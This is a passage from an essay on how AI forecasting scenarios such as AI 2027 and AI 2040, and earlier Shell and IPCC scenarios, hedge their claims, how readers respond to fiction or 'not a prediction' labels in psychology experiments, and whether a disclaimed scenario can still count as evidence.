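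"One of many possible futures" commits an author to almost nothing, because any future consistent with known facts fits that description. In *AI 2027*, the phrase is part of a concession that concrete, numerical claims can depict only one future out of many. That concession doesn't retract the description of the scenario as a "best guess". If you tell a friend that you think the last train leaves at 11:40, but that other times are possible, you have still told her that you think it leaves at 11:40.

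The Citrini memo says it is a scenario and not a prediction, which is more a denial than a hedge. It disowns the claim that these events will happen without saying how likely its authors think they are. The label is compatible with any of the four meanings of "plausible", or with none of them. The Centre for Future Generations told its readers a little more by calling its scenarios plausible as well as not predictive. An investor who sells her shares after reading the memo can't say that its authors told her a crash was likely, though whether they bear any blame for the sale is a separate question.

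The AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* explains "Plan A" as "a recommendation, not a prediction". The group says the story is what it thinks should happen, and that it is "plausible enough to aim for". That is a practical claim, like the claim that a danger is worth preparing for. It is wrong if no realistic route leads to the plan, or if trying for it would do more harm than good. A commenter on the announcement argued that the scenario assumes political leaders will have come to see AI as a race with China by 2028, and that it never considers whether the US government might take over the AI companies. Both objections cast doubt on whether the plan is achievable, rather than on the accuracy of a forecast.

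The label doesn't cover everything in the plan. According to the announcement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments hadn't acted. The recommendation depends on something like this being true, because nobody would need a treaty to delay superintelligence until 2040 if it weren't due until 2070. The authors can say they aren't predicting the treaty, but they have to defend the early date as a forecast. Scott Alexander ran into the same difficulty when he recommended the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He described it as a wish list and not another prediction, immediately after praising Kokotajlo's accuracy as a forecaster, which is relevant only if the wishes depend on forecasts.

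### One hedge and ninety pages

The PDF of *AI 2040* is 90 pages long, according to Timewell's *ai 2040 forecast explained*. A sceptic could say that a few cautious words at the front can't weaken so many pages of flat statements. Van Elswyk's account partly supports this objection. A plain statement signals knowledge by default, and a hedge removes that signal from the statement it is attached to. If you say "I think the plant has wilted. The neighbour forgot to water it", you express doubt that the plant has wilted but not that the neighbour forgot, so a listener can still ask how you know that she did.

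Some openings govern everything that follows, though. If a teacher says "Suppose the bank fails" and then describes customers queuing round the block, nobody asks how she knows about the queue. *Hedging in discourse* helps explain why. Van Elswyk holds that how we interpret a sentence depends on how it connects to the ones before it. In his example, "Phil tickled Stanley. Liz poked him", Liz poked Phil if she was retaliating and Stanley if she was joining in. Similarly, readers can understand "The treaty comes into force" as part of a supposition without a reminder. Van Elswyk's examples are mostly a line or two long, so applying the idea to a whole book is a stretch. Theatre audiences manage something similar for three hours, but only experiments could show whether readers of scenarios do.

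The comparison works for "Suppose", which removes the speaker's commitment to everything in the story. "Plausible" is harder to apply to single sentences, because it describes the story as a whole. If nothing rules out the story, nothing rules out any part of it, and if the story has at least a 5% chance, so does every part. But an author who thinks a war is worth preparing for needn't think the same about the minister's resignation on page 40. Calling the story plausible also doesn't tell readers which parts she thinks are much likelier than the whole. In the ten-step story with an 11% chance, each step was 80% likely given the ones before it, so an author who said only that the story had a real chance of happening would leave out most of what she believed.

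Some statements also fall outside the frame. *AI 2027* says that OpenBrain trained its latest public model with 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, compared with about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. OpenBrain's model is invented, but GPT-4 is real, so if its figure is badly wrong, it should be corrected, whatever the introduction says. Someone commenting on the *AI 2040* announcement noticed a footnote in the plan that had the world economy growing by "200x orders of magnitude" in the 2030s. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the footnote implied growth by a number with 200 zeros, when the intended figure was evidently 200-fold. The footnote was reporting the result of an economic model, and calling the plan a recommendation doesn't excuse a mistake about that result.

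Authors can also renew a hedge partway through a scenario. At the end of its chapters on 2026, *AI 2027* includes a note saying that the forecast up to that point is "substantially more grounded than what follows". It explains that those chapters largely extend existing trends, whereas in 2027 AI systems begin to speed up AI research, which makes events much harder to predict. The note interrupts the story, but it tells readers which chapters deserve more confidence just when they need to know, which another cautious adjective on the first page could not do.

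## Can scenario writers decline to say how likely their stories are?

*AI 2027* is meant to make readers expect something like its story, so the note that separates its 2026 chapters from the rest helps them. Corporate planners and climate researchers usually write several contradictory scenarios instead, and many decline to say which is most likely. They want readers to check whether a decision would turn out well in each scenario, and they think that giving odds would get in the way.

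### Six scenarios and three miracles

The oil company Shell made this way of planning famous. Pierre Wack, the economist who directed its scenario work in the 1970s, distrusted forecasts. He argued in *Scenarios* (1985) that they are often reasonably accurate, because tomorrow is usually much like today, but fail when a company needs them most. In the summer of 1981, the median of five prominent forecasts was for the American economy to grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

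Wack's team began with four scenarios that covered a wide range of futures, but Shell's senior managers couldn't base any decision on them. In September 1972 the team tried again with six. Shell (2013), in a history of its scenario work, describes them as a river that forks into two streams, each with three tributaries. In one stream, the oil-producing countries hold back supply and prices jump by the end of 1975, and the tributaries differ in how the rest of the world copes. In the other, there is somehow enough oil to meet demand.

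The same history calls scenarios "equally plausible futures", and Shell now tells readers that they aren't predictions of what will happen, "or even what will probably happen". Neither description fits the scenarios that made Shell's name. Wack thought the first stream was the most likely, and he wrote the second largely to show managers that their expectations were untenable. The second stream included the "three-miracles" scenario, which required explorers to find huge reserves in every oil region at once, producing countries to pump as much as their customers wanted while inflation eroded their revenue, and no war or accident ever to interrupt supply. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of the necessary finds at 30% in any one region. If there had been only three regions, with independent chances, the chance of success in all three would have been under 3%.

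Wack's team didn't put a percentage on any of the six scenarios, but nobody at the presentation could reasonably have concluded they were equally likely. In 1973 he dropped the second stream. He later wrote that his team knew prices would jump and was unsure only when, how far and how people would react. That October, Arab producers imposed an embargo, and crude oil rose from about $2.50 a barrel to $11 within weeks.

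He also wrote two "phantom" scenarios, in which the shock arrives five or fifteen years late. He considered them illusions, but managers could use them to estimate how much they would regret preparing too early. So a planner can have good reason to include a story she doesn't believe, as long as her readers know she doesn't believe it.

### Reasons for leaving out the numbers

General Electric, which experimented with scenarios at about the same time, did give its scenarios rough probabilities. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett 2009) describes how Ian Wilson, who had led the General Electric work, later adopted the approach Wack used at Shell, as did most corporate planners.

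Some planners leave out probabilities because they fear that managers would prepare for the most likely scenario and ignore the others, even though an unlikely one may be the most dangerous. They have also found that a team can usually agree on which scenarios are plausible but seldom on how likely each one is. Millett, who had worked on more than 100 scenario projects, answers that managers pick favourites anyway, preferring stories that suit their company's culture or their own hopes. He argues that having to state a probability makes them consider likely stories they dislike.

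He also describes how analysts at the research institute Battelle produced the numbers. They listed up to 24 factors that mattered to a question and gave each possible outcome of each factor a starting probability. Then they estimated how much each outcome would make the others more or less likely, and a computer program worked out which combinations came up most often. The estimates were still expert opinion, but colleagues could see and criticise them.

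Shell had a better reason than any of these for refusing. According to Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde, in *Borrowing from Keynes' A Treatise on Probability*, it avoided probabilities in the 1970s and 1980s because they require a complete list of outcomes. A planner who gives her four scenarios 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% is claiming that nothing else can happen, because the figures add up to 100%. But anyone looking twenty years ahead is bound to have missed something. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1937 that there was no scientific basis for calculating any probability about the price of copper or the rate of interest twenty years ahead.

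The planner could set aside 35% for futures she hasn't thought of and share the other 65% among her four stories. She would no longer be falsely claiming that her stories cover every possibility, but she has no evidence about those other futures, so the 35% is hardly more than a number she feels comfortable with. If she changed it to 60%, the probabilities of her four stories would have to shrink to a total of 40%.

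The ratios between the stories' probabilities wouldn't change, though. If she thinks the first story is four times as likely as the last, she can still think so however much probability she sets aside for stories not on her list. An incomplete list is therefore a good reason not to give percentages, but a writer can still compare the stories' likelihoods, as Wack did.

Derbyshire and colleagues raise another difficulty, which is that a percentage alone doesn't show how much its author knows. In their example, Miss Julie considers three tennis matches. She knows both players in the first well and expects it to be very close. She has never heard of either player in the second. In the third, she knows that a professional is playing an amateur, but not which is which. She might reasonably give each player a 50% chance in all three matches, although she knows far more about the first, and many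 people would bet only on that one. A careful forecaster should therefore say what her percentage is based on.

### Forty climate scenarios without odds

Climate researchers had the same argument in public. In 2000 the IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions in the 21st century. Researchers wrote four storylines about population, wealth and technology, then used six computer models to turn them into numbers. They gave no scenario a probability. On its website the IPCC says that none is a central or "best guess" scenario, and that all the scenario groups are "equally sound".

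But the researchers had already judged what to include. They left out "surprise" and "disaster" scenarios as outliers. Their instructions also excluded new climate policies, so none of the 40 scenarios assumes that governments meet the targets of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on emissions. A reader who divided 100% probability among the 40 scenarios would have given a successful climate treaty almost no chance.

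Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford, objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (*Nature*, May 2001) that people must know how likely warming is before they can decide how to combat it. He thought that if the experts wouldn't supply the odds, the scenarios' users would supply their own.

Two of the researchers behind the scenarios, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), replied in the same journal in July with *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*. They argued that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess which is most likely. They thought probabilities would mislead people when the outcome depends on what societies choose to do.

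Climate sensitivity is the amount the Earth would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Researchers can estimate how likely different values are by comparing models with temperature records that go back to 1856. How much coal India burns in 2060, however, depends on decisions that nobody has made yet. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, say that this century may differ from the last as much as the last did from the one before, so past trends are a poor guide to such decisions. They also warn that politicians tend to believe whichever expert probabilities fit their own values.

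A minister who asks how likely her country is to cut its emissions is partly asking what she will do herself, and an expert can't sensibly answer that for her. But an engineer choosing the height of a sea wall can't influence the world's emissions, so he needs some idea of how likely each level is. If the experts won't tell him, he has to guess, and he knows less than they do. Grubler and Nakicenovic seem to be right about the minister, and Schneider seems to be right about the engineer.

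Schneider's fear came true later in July 2001, when researchers estimating the odds of different amounts of warming assumed that all 35 of their emissions scenarios were equally likely. Equal weighting isn't neutral, because the result depends on what one counts. The IPCC had picked out six scenarios as illustrations, three from a family called A1 and one from each of the other three families. Giving the four families equal weight puts A1's chance at 25%, while giving the six illustrations equal weight puts it at 50%. Authors who call scenarios "equally sound" invite this mistake unless they add that they don't mean "equally likely".

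Lempert and colleagues suggest starting from the decision, which avoids most of the problem. Suppose a town can spend £3 million on a reservoir that would save it £10 million if the next decade is dry. The reservoir is worth building if the chance of a dry decade is above 30%. If one expert says 50% and another says 80%, the town can build it without settling who is right. Analysts can use a computer to do something similar across thousands of scenarios, looking for a policy that does fairly well in most of them and for the few conditions in which it would fail.

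Scenarios without odds are most useful here. But if the experts' estimates run from 10% to 50%, the town still has to decide whom to believe. Lempert and colleagues accept that a few probabilities will remain at the end, for the risks that even the best policy leaves.

### How a high scenario became "business as usual"

The next generation of climate scenarios had the kind of problem Schneider had predicted. RCP8.5 was the highest of four pathways that climate modellers adopted around 2010, named for its 8.5 watts of extra heating per square metre of the Earth's surface by 2100. It came without a probability, but many researchers studying the effects of climate change called it "business as usual", which sounds like a forecast of what will happen if nobody does anything new.

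In a January 2020 comment in *Nature*, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued that it was misleading to present RCP8.5 as the likely result of present policies. They described it as a high-end future that had become increasingly implausible, since the world would have to burn about five times as much coal by the end of the century. In their view, researchers could still use it to explore extreme risks.

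Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues replied later that year that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had matched the pathway to within 1%, and that it was still the best match to mid-century. Hausfather and Peters answered that fossil fuel emissions were heading well below it. The two sides were partly arguing about different things, since a pathway can be about right for total emissions until 2050 and much too high for coal in 2100, a difference that a single label for the whole century hides.

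Climate modellers have since lowered the top of the range. In 2025, Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues first circulated a set of scenarios for the next round of climate models, and its highest pathway has lower emissions than RCP8.5. They now consider emissions as high as RCP8.5's implausible, because renewable energy has become cheaper and governments have adopted climate policies. Wack had done much the same when he dropped his second stream. Neither he nor the modellers needed a percentage to tell readers that a future they had once included was no longer worth planning for. The modellers might have prevented much of the confusion by describing RCP8.5 from the start as unlikely but worth testing plans against.

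### One story or ten endings

The Centre for Future Generations decided against giving likelihoods to the scenarios in *The future of AI* because it wanted policymakers to think about each possibility, and the decisions that could lead there, without a ranking. The five scenarios have two endings each and differ mainly in whether AI speeds up its own development or levels off, and in whether one developer dominates or many compete.

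Readers can learn things from this set that they couldn't from a single story. In the scenario called "Plateau", a company named FrontierAI bets on one enormous training run in 2027. In one ending the run disappoints, investors leave, and AI becomes a cheap and useful tool. In the other it succeeds, a rival soon releases a similar model that anyone can download, and hackers use versions of it with the safeguards removed. Freely available models do a lot of good in the first ending and a lot of harm in the second. A minister who read only one ending might subsidise such models without precautions or ban them, depending on which she read. If she reads both, she can look for a policy that would do reasonably well either way, such as allowing the models while paying for better cyber defences.

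Authors can also use several endings to record a disagreement. The Centre's staff first assumed that an AI arms race would lead to open conflict. After feedback from outside experts, they added a second ending in which the rivals settle into a long standoff. *AI 2027* had to use a single date, although its writers disagreed by years.

Readers can't tell from the ten endings which to worry about most. The nine yes-or-no questions allow 512 combinations of answers, which the Centre's staff reduced to about ten groups, partly to avoid overwhelming readers. So a kind of future that appears in four of the ten endings isn't necessarily twice as likely as one that appears in two. The stories in a set may also differ in status. Shell's Sky 2050 scenario, for example, assumes that the world limits warming to 1.5°C and works backwards from there, and Shell describes its assumptions as technically possible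 but "not necessarily plausible".

The Centre does express some views about likelihood outside the stories. One of its main conclusions is that a future without disruption from AI is unlikely. Its notes on method also mention a forecast from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. The median forecaster expected AI systems to score 1.21 by the end of 2025 on a test of research skills, where 1 represents a strong solution to the tasks. The Centre used the same figure for its fastest scenario. So the first year of the scenario that looks most extreme was roughly what those forecasters expected, though readers learn this only from the notes.

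A set of scenarios without odds is also hard to grade. In "Plateau", progress levels off by late 2026. That hasn't happened, but the Centre has no forecast to withdraw, because it never said it would. It also shouldn't get much credit if another ending turns out to be close, since it didn't predict that one either and published nine others.

*AI 2027* looks a little like a set of scenarios, because it splits into two endings when the leading company has to decide whether to slow down. Its authors thought the race ending more plausible and, like Wack, gave readers that ranking. But they gave it in the material around the story and not at the split, where readers could easily take the two endings to be equally likely. Even a clear ranking leaves the odds open, because "likelier" could mean 55 to 45 or 95 to 5. Since members of the team would give different odds for the slowdown, each could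 have printed his own figure beside the split, as the project's authors now do for their dates.

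## Do readers discount a story labeled fiction or "only a scenario"?

Printing odds beside the split in *AI 2027* would help only if readers took them into account, and the same is true of the disclaimers at the front of most scenarios. A writer who says "a scenario, not a prediction" presumably expects readers to believe less of the story. Psychologists have tested similar expectations since at least the early 1990s, mostly with short stories unrelated to forecasting.

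### A murder as news, fiction and a dream

In the best-known experiments, Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, gave students a nine-page story called "Murder at the Mall", in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death. Some students read that it was a report from an Ohio newspaper. Others read that it was a short story from a fiction magazine and that any resemblance to real people was coincidental. All of them then answered questions about matters the story touches on but never discusses, such as how common fatal stabbings are in Ohio malls and whether psychiatric patients should be free to go out unsupervised.

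The 97 students in the first experiment gave much the same answers under either label, as did the 69 in the second, who saw the label at the top of every page. In the third, with 274 students, Green and Brock added a label that placed the story further from reality, describing it as a doctor's dream from the proceedings of a conference on dreams. This label made no clear difference either.

About a third of the readers in each of these experiments couldn't say correctly afterwards whether they had read fact or fiction. They may have skimmed the label, though most remembered the plot well, or they may have thought they were being asked for their own opinion. (The story was true; Green and Brock had adapted it from a nonfiction book by Sherwin Nuland.) Among the students who did remember the label, the results were inconsistent. In the first experiment, the fiction readers thought violence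 was more common than the news readers did. In the second, the news readers were closer to the story's message on two of the four measures.

Appel and Richter (2007) found that the persuasive effects of fictional stories increased over time, possibly because people remember what happened in a story for longer than they remember that it was fiction.

In their fourth experiment, Green and Brock made the label hard to miss by having students circle "fiction" or "nonfiction" before they began reading, then showing them the right answer. The students read a gentler story, about a starving boy and his dog on an ice floe who each resist the temptation to eat the other. Of the 165 readers, all but 11 could identify the label afterwards. On a seven-point scale, the readers agreed with statements about loyalty and friendship a quarter of a point more than 135 students who hadn't read the story. Once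 again, it made no detectable difference whether they thought the story was true.

An experiment of this size would probably have missed the effect even if the fiction label had halved the story's influence. The two groups of about 80 readers would then have differed by roughly 0.17 points, while individual answers typically varied by about 0.6 points around the average. Four experiments together make it unlikely that readers ignore a story entirely because it is fiction, but they don't rule out a moderate discount.

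Green and Brock think that stories persuade by absorbing readers, which they call *transportation*. In their second experiment, they asked readers to circle anything in the story that rang false. The more absorbed readers circled about four places on average, and the less absorbed more than ten. In their review of later research, Green and Appel (2024) also discuss the possibility that absorption reduces resistance to persuasion. In Green and Brock's fourth experiment, students asked to look for words too hard for a ten-year-old became less absorbed in the story and took on less of its message. How people read the story seemed to matter more than whether they took it for fact.

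These readers weren't obviously wrong to learn from fiction. People can sensibly learn something about loyalty from an invented dog, just as they can learn about the dolphins from Fowler's novel. But an invented stabbing is no evidence of how often real stabbings happen, and the fiction readers seem to have treated it as evidence.

Green and Brock also asked about general beliefs, not whether readers expected the story's events to happen, so their measures differ from what a scenario writer cares about. A disclaimer might stop people from expecting a particular scandal in a particular month but still leave them much surer than before that AI research is about to speed up. If so, whether the disclaimer worked would depend on which of these beliefs the writer wanted to prevent.

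### Calling the story a fake

The fiction label may do so little partly because readers, though they understand it, don't take "fiction" to mean "false". In *The Influence of Paratext on Narrative Persuasion*, Appel and Malečkar (2012) first asked 135 students what they expected from news reports, fiction and fake stories, meaning untrue stories intended to deceive. The students rated news above 4 out of 5 for both trustworthiness and usefulness, fiction about 3, and fakes about 2. They also expected fiction to absorb them the most.

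Appel and Malečkar then ran an experiment with 186 adults from a British online panel. Three groups read a shortened version of the murder story, presented as news, as fiction or as a fake, and a fourth group read an unrelated story. Everyone then rated how dangerous psychiatric patients are on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 3.9 in the group that read the unrelated story, 4.8 among the news readers, 4.9 among the fiction readers and 4.5 among those who thought the story was a fake. That last group learned before reading that the story was untrue, but it still raised their ratings more than half as much as it raised the fiction readers' ratings.

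The fake label reduced the story's influence compared with the fiction label, apparently because readers were less absorbed. Compared with the news label, it made a difference only among people who enjoy thinking hard. Each of these groups had about 40 people, and Appel and Malečkar point out that they used only one story, a gripping one.

A scenario writer can hardly call her own work fake, since she wants people to take it seriously. "Only a scenario" is probably closer to "fiction" than to "fake", because it describes the kind of text without warning that the content is false. The distinction seems to matter on social media too. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025) reports experiments in which people saw posts with or without a warning label. The label "AI-Generated" reduced belief in a post's main claim by 0.14 standard deviations, a small effect. "Manipulated", which suggests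 an intent to mislead, reduced it by 0.27. For the same reason, "Not a prediction" might make readers discount a story a little more than "scenario" does, though none of these experiments tested it.

*Amazing but true*, from 2014, suggests instead that readers rely more on stories presented as factual when they revise their beliefs about the world. Its participants read story synopses, vignettes from websites, or narratives about relationships and war. Across several dozen studies, stories shift beliefs somewhat on average, and comparisons between fictional and factual ones have given mixed results. Few researchers have varied the label and kept the story the same. Tisinger did so in 2010, with 130 people and an episode of *Law & Order: SVU* about assisted suicide. *The Persuasive Effects of Narrative Entertainment*, a meta-analysis, includes that trial but doesn't separate its results by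 label.

Labeling a story fiction doesn't seem to make people more willing to read it when they expect to disagree with it. In a study that Appel and colleagues completed in 2025, people's interest in reading a story depended on their existing beliefs to the same degree whether it was presented as fiction or as fact. Calling a scenario fiction is therefore unlikely to win over sceptics who would have avoided a forecast.

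Praise may have more effect than a disclaimer. Schwerin, in *The Influence of Paratext on Readers' Perception of Stories and Narrative Experiences*, told readers that short stories had either low or high literary merit. Readers rated the stories with the better description as higher in quality and more influential on their attitudes, though these were self-reports, not measured changes in attitude. Scenarios often open with their authors' credentials and past successes as well as a disclaimer, and the two may affect readers in opposite ways.

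### Errors picked up in passing

Scenarios also contain statements about the present, such as how much computing power went into GPT-4. Readers of stories pick up this kind of detail easily. In three experiments, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003, *Learning facts from fiction*) had people read short stories that mentioned facts about the world and then take a general knowledge test. The readers used the stories to answer the questions, even when the stories got fairly well-known facts wrong.

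Elizabeth Marsh and Lisa Fazio then looked for ways to prevent this in *Learning errors from fiction* (2006). Warning students that the stories contained errors made no difference. Rewriting the stories for twelve-year-olds, which should have left students more attention for checking, didn't help either. Making them look for errors after every sentence did help, but they still picked some up. Dreyer (2013), summarizing the research, notes that about 5% of the errors readers had spotted still turned up in their test answers.

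Drawing attention to a claim without saying whether it is right may backfire. Eslick, Fazio and Marsh (2011), in *Ironic Effects of Drawing Attention to Story Errors*, highlighted phrases in red and asked readers to judge whether they were correct. Readers were later more likely to repeat the highlighted errors, perhaps because the colour made them easier to remember.

These results suggest that a general warning on the first page, the hedge scenario writers use most, does little to keep readers from learning errors. The note that *AI 2027* puts after its 2026 chapters may work slightly better, but it doesn't ask readers to check anything, and the students who learned fewer errors had to stop and check each sentence. Readers may also remember a wrong figure about a real AI system after they have forgotten the label, which is one more reason to correct the figure.

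### When "can happen" sounds likely

Many authors avoid the word "fiction" and rely on "could", "may" or "possible". The psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Petra Filkuková studied how people use such words in *Can > Will: Predictions of What Can Happen Are Extreme, but Believed to Be Probable* (2013). If a laptop's battery usually lasts seven or eight hours and occasionally ten, people asked to complete the sentence "The battery can last ... hours" tend to choose something like ten, although that is rare. But people who hear that something can happen think it fairly probable.

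The word "possible" has the same problem. People asked how likely a "possible" event is typically answer 40–50%, according to Juanchich's *A pragmatic view of verbal probabilities* (2013). But when people are shown a range of outcomes and asked which one is possible, they mostly pick the highest or the lowest. "Unlikely" usually conveys a chance of 10–40%, but later work by Juanchich and colleagues describes people using it for outcomes above the top of the range of outcomes, which had no chance of happening.

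Suppose an economist thinks there is one chance in twenty that unemployment will reach 12%. She writes that it "could reach 12%", and a reader who has heard nothing else takes this to mean about an even chance. His estimate is ten times hers, though she chose her words carefully and he understood them in the ordinary way. On van Elswyk's account, he is entitled to conclude only that there is some chance. But readers evidently conclude more, and an author who knows this can't treat "could" as a precaution. Some listeners seem partly aware that speakers choose values near the top of the range of possible values, so they may correct for it, though probably not by enough.

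Readers may overestimate bad outcomes in particular. In *Interpretations of "can" and "will" in Consumer Communication About Risks and Benefits*, Filkukova and Teigen ran five experiments about products such as cosmetics and drugs, asking people how often a product would have the effects that it "can" have. People thought harmful side effects were more frequent than the intended benefits. If the same holds for scenarios, readers will overestimate a possible catastrophe more than a possible cure for cancer. But this is weak evidence about scenarios, because a side effect in a leaflet is very different from an AI takeover.

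Teigen (2025) explained in a lecture that "a chance" and "a possibility" draw attention to the event happening, while "a doubt" and "uncertain" remind people that it may not happen. "One plausible path" seems to belong with the first pair. An author who thinks her story has a 5% chance of happening would probably do better to write at the top, "this probably won't happen, but it's worth preparing for".

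### Numbers, notes and several endings

A percentage avoids the confusion over "possible", but authors may fear that admitting uncertainty will make readers trust them less. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers*, tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. People read figures on subjects such as immigration and global warming, some of which came with a numerical range or a verbal warning that the figure was uncertain. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the warning was in words. The figures described the present, so the experiments don't show how people would react to a forecast with a wide margin. They do suggest that authors would lose less trust by giving a range than by hedging vaguely.

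Ranges can also mislead, because some people treat every value in a range as equally likely. *AI 2027*, for example, gives a range of ten weeks to five years for how long AI systems will need to overtake humans at everything, with a median of about one year. A reader who spread the chances evenly over that range would expect it to take about two and a half years. Printing the median beside the range, as the scenario does, should reduce this mistake.

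Some evidence supports notes that appear next to the claim and get readers to think about whether it is right. Writing several endings has the least support, since nobody in these experiments read a story with more than one. A second ending could plausibly make the first seem less inevitable, but readers might also remember only the more dramatic one.

None of these experiments used a forecasting scenario, so applying their results to *AI 2027* takes some guesswork. Its readers are probably more interested in the subject than students who read about a murder for course credit, and many will have looked up the authors. That could make them more careful or more absorbed. Actual events are hard to interpret too. Nobody could tell how markets would have reacted to the Citrini memo without its disclaimer, and the confusion over the year 2027 might have been worse without Alexander's explanation.

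A label can also get lost when people quote a scenario. A paper on *Real Readers and James Frey's A Million Little Pieces* suggests that readers who have no information about whether a text is fiction may rely on what they have read before. A paragraph from a scenario, with its dates, figures and footnotes, looks more like a report than a novel. Someone who quotes the paragraph will usually leave out the preface but include any odds given in the paragraph itself.

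Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty. They could give one group a scenario with its disclaimer, a second group the same scenario without it, and a third group a version with a probability beside each major event. A few weeks later, they could ask everyone what they expect to happen and by when. The delay matters because people act on a scenario long after reading its disclaimer.

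## If a scenario is not testimony, can it still be evidence?

An experiment of that kind could show what readers of a disclaimed scenario expect, but not whether they have good reason to expect it. Suppose an economist who has spent her career studying bank failures writes a story in which a large bank collapses next spring, and says at the top that she isn't predicting this. She hasn't given her word that any bank will fail, but it would be odd if readers could learn no more from her story than from one by somebody who knows nothing about banks. How much they can learn depends on why people's words give us reasons to believe things at all.

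### A guarantee or a clue

On the *assurance view*, a speaker gives her hearer a reason to believe something by guaranteeing that it is true. Moran holds that she does this by explicitly taking responsibility for its truth. Goldberg quotes him as adding that she publicly gives her words this value by presenting them as an assertion. It seems to follow that an author who declines to present her story as an assertion gives readers no reason of this kind.

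Hinchman's *Assertion and Testimony* starts from the grammatical point that we assert a proposition but tell a person. He thinks that when you tell someone something, you offer them reasons that rest on your own trustworthiness, much as an adviser does. A scenario writer who says "This is not a prediction" is roughly refusing to make that offer.

On the *evidential view*, words are a clue to what the speaker thinks. If a careful friend says that the shop is open, she probably believes it, and if she believes it, it is probably open. A disclaimer can't cancel this kind of inference, just as a burglar's footprints remain evidence even if he denies they are his. The economist's readers can still ask why someone who knows so much about banks chose to write about this collapse.

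Graham (2020), in *Critical Review of Richard Moran's The Exchange of Words*, rejects Moran's argument against treating words as clues. Moran argues that a detective trusts a cigarette butt less once he learns that somebody left it to make him believe something. Speakers always choose their words on purpose, so if words were only clues, they would be planted ones. Graham answers that whether a planted clue deserves less trust depends on why someone planted it. Hikers who pile up stones to mark a path also mean to influence what other people believe, and nobody trusts the stones less for it. He adds that asking people is the only way to learn many of their beliefs.

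Graham seems right about ordinary conversation, but Moran's worry applies more strongly to disclaimed scenarios. The author chooses every event in such a story and hasn't given her word that she chose them for their likelihood. Lifland told AXRP that his team wrote a scenario partly because a story feels more pressing and real than an abstract argument. That isn't dishonest, but readers who treat a story as evidence have to allow for it.

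A disclaimer may also weaken the clue. On Graham's reading, Moran thinks that an eavesdropper gets the same reason to believe a speaker as the person addressed, though only the person addressed can complain. Anyone can see that a speaker who faces complaints has a motive to be careful. If the economist's disclaimer protects her from complaints, she has less of that motive, and her story is weaker evidence than a forecast would be. It is still some evidence, because her colleagues would laugh at her if the story were silly.

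According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moran and Hinchman, who both hold the assurance view, have required the speaker to be reliable as well as to give a guarantee. A paper on *the epistemology of testimonial trust* describes a dilemma here. If a guarantee is enough, two people with bad judgment could create good reasons for belief just by trusting each other. If the speaker must also be reliable, the guarantee seems to add nothing. The economist's disclaimer would still matter if only reliability counted, because someone who is usually right when she says that a bank will fail needn't be right when she imagines one failing.

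Graham also says that people can hedge an assertion but not an assurance. If so, even *AI 2027* doesn't assure anyone that its events will happen. It assures readers that the story is its writers' best guess, and readers must still infer any conclusion about AI from the fact that these people made that guess. On this strict version of the assurance view, readers of nearly every scenario depend on evidence for their beliefs about the future, however the scenario is labelled.

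Readers can get arguments from a scenario without relying on a guarantee or on what the author believes. Moran distinguishes between believing what you say and having the justification you claim to have. A good lawyer, for example, may have an excellent argument for a conclusion she doesn't accept. The economist may not believe that a bank will collapse in the spring, but she may have good reasons for thinking that a rumour could empty one in a day. If she gives those reasons, perhaps in a footnote, readers can judge them.

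### Reading someone else's diary

Suppose you find your grandmother's diary and read that it snowed on her wedding day. She wasn't telling anyone about the snow, but you have learned about it from her words. Jennifer Lackey accounts for such cases by distinguishing two kinds of testimony. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports her definitions, a person gives *speaker testimony* when she reasonably intends to convey some information, at least partly through the content of what she communicates. She gives *hearer testimony*, the only kind your grandmother gave you, when her hearer reasonably takes her to be conveying information in that way, whether or not she means to.

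Philosophers disagree about whether testimony is one concept with two halves. In *Testimony is not disjunctive* (2022), Graham argues that the word "testimony" has several meanings. He calls a belief testimony-based only when it comes from a speaker making an offer and a hearer accepting it, which he likens to a handshake. Reading a diary involves no such exchange, so the beliefs you form from it aren't testimony-based in his sense, but he needn't deny that you know about the snow.

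A disclaimed scenario is a little like the diary, since readers may learn something from it even though the author hasn't told them that its events will happen. But it isn't hearer testimony that they will happen, because Lackey's definition covers only what a reader can reasonably take the author to convey. You can reasonably take the diary to convey that it snowed, because people don't usually make up the weather in their diaries. A reader who has seen the words "not a prediction" can't reasonably take the economist to be conveying that a bank will collapse in spring.

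The story could be hearer testimony about something more modest, for instance that a rumour can empty a bank in a day. Readers could reasonably take this from it even if the economist was thinking only about her plot. Statements about the present, such as how much money a real bank holds, are ordinary speaker testimony, because the disclaimer covers only the future.

Readers also learn from things other than the story's content. Graham points out that if you decide a man is Scottish because of his accent, you aren't believing him, even if he said "I'm Scottish." Similarly, a reader might infer that the economist is worried about banks from the fact that she spent a year writing about one. Such evidence may be the most useful in the document, but it isn't testimony of either sort.

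Lackey's work might also encourage scenario writers, because she thinks people can learn from a speaker who isn't justified in believing what she says. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts one of her examples. An optometrist warns you that eye drops will make your vision unreliable for several hours. You ignore the warning, see a puppy in a field, and call a friend to tell her about it. You weren't justified in believing you saw a puppy, but the drops had already worn off, your vision was fine, and your friend knows nothing about the appointment. She seems to have good grounds for believing you.

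An author's doubts about her own scenario needn't make it worthless as evidence, as long as what she writes tends to be true. But while someone who accepts an eyewitness report relies on the witness's eyesight, a scenario's reader relies on the author's ability to imagine the future correctly, and we can test that only by looking at her track record.

### What the author and reader are trying to do

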